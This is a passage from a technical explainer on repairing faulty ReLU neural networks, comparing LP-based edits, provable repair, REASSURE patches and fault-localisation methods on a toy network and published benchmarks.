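Suppose we don't know the true rule and have only one failure, $(0.9, 0.3)$, which should be in class A but has a score of $-0.45$. Here $h_1 = 0.2$ and $h_2 = 0.6$. If we change the two output weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ and the constant by $\Delta_0$, the new score is

$$-0.45 + 0.2\,\Delta_1 + 0.6\,\Delta_2 + \Delta_0.$$

This has to be positive, which is a linear requirement, so an LP can find the smallest change that works. If we measure size by the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change is to raise the constant by just over 0.45. But that makes the constant about 0.2, so the whole left triangle wrongly switches to class A. If we instead minimise the largest single change, all three numbers rise by just over 0.25. The constant becomes slightly positive, and the left triangle again switches to class A.

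The same thing can happen in trained networks. Fu and Li examined digit classifiers repaired with a method by Ben Goldberger and colleagues, which searches for the smallest change to the output layer. The repair was meant to remove watermarks, which are images the network was deliberately trained to give arbitrary labels. Removing 25 of them lowered test accuracy from 96.8% to 6.7%.

We can protect other inputs by adding constraints for them to the LP. Requiring the right class everywhere in the square would force the weight on $h_2$ to be 0, but we would again need the true rule to write those constraints.

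### Separating patterns from values

Editing the output layer is relatively simple because no ReLU comes after it. The weights of an earlier layer determine both where units switch and what values they pass on. As we change such a weight, the output at a given input follows one formula until a unit switches and then follows another, so a single LP can't describe how the output changes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) avoid the problem in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* by using a separate copy of the network for each of the two jobs.

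1. Make an activation copy and a value copy with the same weights.
2. Run the activation copy on the input and record which units are on.
3. Run the value copy with those on/off states, whatever the signs of its own preactivations. Its output is the output of the combined network.
4. Choose one layer of the value copy to edit. For each input to be repaired, calculate how the output depends on that layer's weights.
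5. Write the required outputs as linear inequalities and use an LP to find the smallest edit. If the LP has no solution, no edit to this layer of the value copy can work.

Before the edit, the combined network computes the same function as the original. Afterwards, the activation patterns are still the same, because the activation copy hasn't changed. In the recursion for the local affine map, the matrices $D^{(k)}$ are therefore fixed and the edited weight matrix appears only once. The output at input $x$ is exactly

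$$N(x) + J_x \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ lists the weight changes and $J_x$ is a fixed matrix for that input. If we edited two layers at once, their changes would multiply each other and the problem would no longer be linear.

The drawback is that neighbouring pieces can now give different scores at their shared border. Suppose we lower the bias of $h_2$ by 0.45 in the value copy only, which raises the score at $(0.9, 0.3)$ to zero. Near $(0.55, 0.55)$, the score is now $-0.05$ just above the diagonal and 0.40 just below it, although both sides belong to class B. The result is also no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and it has twice as many parameters.

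### From points to whole polytopes

The method can also repair every input in a polytope. The edit doesn't move the regions, and the network stays affine inside each one. So if the outputs at a region's corners satisfy the linear requirements, the outputs everywhere else in the region do too. The program lists the regions inside the polytope and repairs their corners. It treats a corner shared by two regions as two points, one for each region, because the regions' affine formulas may differ there after the edit.

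In the four-triangle network, suppose we can change only the weight on $h_2$. Repairing the single point $(0.9, 0.3)$ requires raising the weight to just above $-0.25$, which leaves about a third of the misclassified area wrong. If we repair the whole misclassified triangle instead, the corner $(1, 0.125)$ requires a weight of 0, which leaves no errors.

Polytope repair needs a complete list of the regions in the polytope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur used it only on lines and planes. The table shows their largest experiment on each task.

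| Network | Inputs repaired | Effect on similar inputs | Loss on other inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, nine classes of photograph | 752 difficult photographs | not tested | 5.3 percentage points | 8.5 minutes |
| Digit classifier | 100 lines from a clean digit to a foggy copy | accuracy on foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 62.4% | 2.4 percentage points | 11 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 10 plane slices containing violations | 94.7% of 5,466 other violations corrected | none of 5,466 correct points | 21 seconds |

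In each case, the repair met all the requirements, but not every layer could be repaired. For SqueezeNet, seven of the ten layers could be, two provably could not, and the attempt on the last ran out of time. The 5.3-point loss in accuracy is for the layer where repair reduced accuracy the least. That figure is a little optimistic because the same images were used to choose the layer and to measure the loss.

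Fine-tuning, which continues training on the inputs to be repaired, lowered SqueezeNet's accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points and caused errors on 650 of the ACAS Xu inputs that had been classified correctly. On foggy digits, though, the better of two fine-tuning settings reached 79.5% accuracy in under two seconds and lost only 3.2 percentage points on clean digits, while the other lost 31.4. Provable repair is therefore more predictable, and it guarantees correct results on the listed inputs, but it doesn't always generalize better to new ones.

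SqueezeNet's mistakes are the closest to ordinary errors, and we don't know whether repairing them helped with any other photographs. Sotoudeh and Thakur had no suitable test set because the difficult photographs have no common feature.

### Adding a patch to one region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network for each faulty region. An LP finds an affine function $p(x)$ that corrects the outputs in the region with the smallest possible maximum change. A second part, the support network $g(x)$, limits where the correction applies. For a region described by $m$ inequalities $a_i x \le b_i$, let $q_i = \gamma(b_i - a_i x)$ and

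$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(q_i + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q_i)\big] - m + 1\Big).$$

Inside the region, every bracket is 1, so $g = 1$. Outside it, $g$ falls to zero over a short distance, which is shorter for larger $\gamma$. The patch is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p + Kg - K) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-p + Kg - K),$$

where $K$ is at least as large as $|p|$ anywhere in the domain. It equals $p$ inside the region and zero wherever $g$ is zero. Since it consists only of ReLUs, the repaired network is still an ordinary, continuous ReLU network.

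Fu and Li prove that if $\gamma$ is large enough, the patch does not affect regions that don't touch the repaired one, and neighbouring regions that were correct stay correct. They leave for future work the question of how large $\gamma$ has to be.

REASSURE's specifications apply to whole regions, and for a classifier that normally means one correct class per region. In the four-triangle network, assigning the entire right triangle to class A would correct errors covering 6.4% of the square but create new ones covering 5.9%, because inputs with $x_1 + x_2$ below 1.125 belong to class B. We could instead patch only the misclassified triangle, using $p = x_1 - x_2$ to cancel $h_2$ there. That corrects every error without changing the bottom triangle, but we have to know where the misclassified triangle is first.

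### How far a patch carries over

Fu and Li repaired an MNIST classifier with a test accuracy of 98.0%, using misclassified images from the test set. Repairing 10, 20, 50 and 100 images raised the accuracy to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the repaired images alone account for these gains, with no sign that the patches corrected any other errors. Provable repair of the same 100 images lowered the accuracy to 96.1%.

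REASSURE looks better when the specification covers a larger area. In a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, Fu and Li found 87 regions that violated a rule about turning away from a nearby aircraft. REASSURE corrected all 87 and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, while provable repair lowered it to 85.6%. After Fu and Li removed redundant inequalities, each patch needed about 66 parameters, so repairing all the regions added roughly 5,700 parameters to a network that had about 3,000.

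Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, tested REASSURE and provable repair on adversarial copies of MNIST digits. After each repair, they tried ten other adversarial copies of the same digit. In two fully connected networks, REASSURE corrected at most 11% of these, and sometimes under 1%, without reducing accuracy. In a convolutional network, it corrected up to 51%. Provable repair corrected between 22% and 92% across the three networks but reduced accuracy by as much as 77 percentage points. A single region therefore often contains few of the failures around even one image.

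In their tests on 35 ACAS Xu networks, REASSURE changed the advice for 85% of separate test points on average, which seems to contradict its guarantee of local changes. Perhaps $\gamma$ was too small, or many test points lay in patched regions. ART, which trains the network using verified bounds instead of listing regions, corrected all the tested violations and changed only 5% of the advice.

### Repair without a list of regions

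Chi and colleagues' own tool, PatchPro, attaches a patch to a box around a known image instead of to a region. It trains the patch until a bound proves that the network classifies the whole box correctly. On MNIST, it corrected every tested failure in the boxes without losing accuracy. For larger networks, it trains the patches on sampled hidden activations, without this proof.

For an image outside all the boxes, PatchPro applies the patches trained for the class that the original network predicts. If that prediction is an ordinary error, the patches may reinforce it. Chi and colleagues say such errors are outside the scope of their method.

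Other recent methods also guarantee only what they can check without regions. *WARP* (2026) edits an inner layer of a language transformer by solving a series of quadratic programs, which are like LPs with a quadratic objective. If the series converges, each repaired text gets the right class by a set margin, and further constraints protect a list of other texts. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a basic method that bounds how much the hidden features can vary among similar inputs, then uses a solver to adjust the final layer.

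Choosing which weights to edit is much harder than editing a layer chosen in advance. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most $k$ weights can make a network satisfy a specification. Even if each weight can take only finitely many values, the edited network must satisfy the specification on every input, and checking this for a single choice of edits is already difficult. The paper conjectures that the problem is among the hardest of its kind.

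### Ranking suspicious units

Programmers often locate a bug by comparing a run that fails with one that works. *MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to the units of a hidden layer, for example when a digit classifier often labels other digits as 1.

1. Freeze the network up to a chosen hidden layer and train a new output layer on top. The new weights show how important each unit is for each class.
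2. Compare the importance of the units for images correctly labelled as 1 with their importance for images wrongly labelled as 1. Units that matter mainly for the wrong ones are suspicious.
3. Choose new training images of 1s that don't activate the suspicious units, mix each with three random images, and retrain.

In one example, training on 500 selected images and 1,500 random ones raised the accuracy on 1s from 81% to 91%. Training on 40,000 generated images without selection raised it to only 87%, and training on all the misclassified 1s lowered it to 77%. Across their simpler tasks, Ma and colleagues improved accuracy from 75% to 93% on average. The original classifiers were very weak, so the gains may be much smaller for a good one.

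The choice of comparison can change which unit looks suspicious. In the four-triangle network, both units are on for every failure. The table shows how often each is on for correctly classified inputs drawn evenly from the square.

| Comparison group | $h_1$ on | $h_2$ on | More suspicious unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct inputs | 47% | 47% | neither |
| Correctly labelled B | 19% | 50% | $h_1$ |
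| Correctly labelled A | 100% | 40% | $h_2$ |

Only the last comparison points to $h_2$. We can settle the question by editing the output weights, since no change to the weight on $h_1$ alone corrects every error.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method, SHARPEN, in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. It ranks layers and units by their estimated contribution to the wrong output, then uses an evolutionary search to adjust the highest-ranked units. They tested it on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network assign almost any image to one class. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, SHARPEN cut the triggers' success rate by 98.7% on average and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

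SHARPEN ranks the units in the backdoor example by comparing the attacked network with a clean version from before the attack. Anyone who has the clean version could use it instead of repairing the attacked one. The researchers also already know the original fault, because they put it in the training images. The ranking finds units that carry its effects.

### Grouping failures by what they show

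Failures can also be grouped by content, without looking inside the network. In the unit square, removing $h_2$ from the score corrects every failure, so six failures in a random test set would be evidence of a single fault.

This is why Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count clusters of similar failures instead. They take the method from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which describes it as an approximation because it assumes that failures in different clusters have different causes. That assumption can easily be wrong. For example, the failures $(0.6, 0.54)$ and $(0.98, 0.3)$ are far apart in the square, but both come from the weight on $h_2$.

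CAFD, a detector by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, also uses the content of images to choose which ones to label. It finds concepts in each image with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and estimates from the training set how strongly each concept is associated with misclassification. A linear classifier combines these estimates with the network's outputs, its uncertainty and distances between images.

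When each method could select only 1% to 5% of the images, the share of faults CAFD detected was on average 10% to 19% higher than the next-best method's. But the "faults" in this measure are clusters of similar-looking images, so a method that uses image content may have an advantage. A useful check would be to repair the classifier using half the images in a cluster and see whether it improves more on the other half than on images in other clusters.

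### One fault in many regions, many faults in one

The repair experiments give some evidence that one fault can affect many regions. In the ACAS Xu network, an edit to the last layer based on ten slices also corrected nearly 95% of the violations tested outside those slices. In the simplified collision network, violations of one rule occurred in 87 regions. REASSURE patched each region separately, though the violations may well have had a common cause.

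A region can also contain errors with different causes. Suppose the constant in the four-triangle network were $-0.45$ instead of $-0.25$, while the weight on $h_2$ remained $-1$. The constant would cause errors in both the top and right triangles, and $h_2$ would cause more in the right one. Correcting the constant would leave the original misclassified triangle, and removing $h_2$ would leave a strip of errors across both triangles. Both kinds of error in the right triangle have the same activation pattern.

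Chu and colleagues' coat classifier probably has this problem on a larger scale, since nearly all its training errors are in one region. But in most image classifiers, nearly every failure is in a different region, so treating each faulty region as a separate fault would count almost every failure as a new fault.
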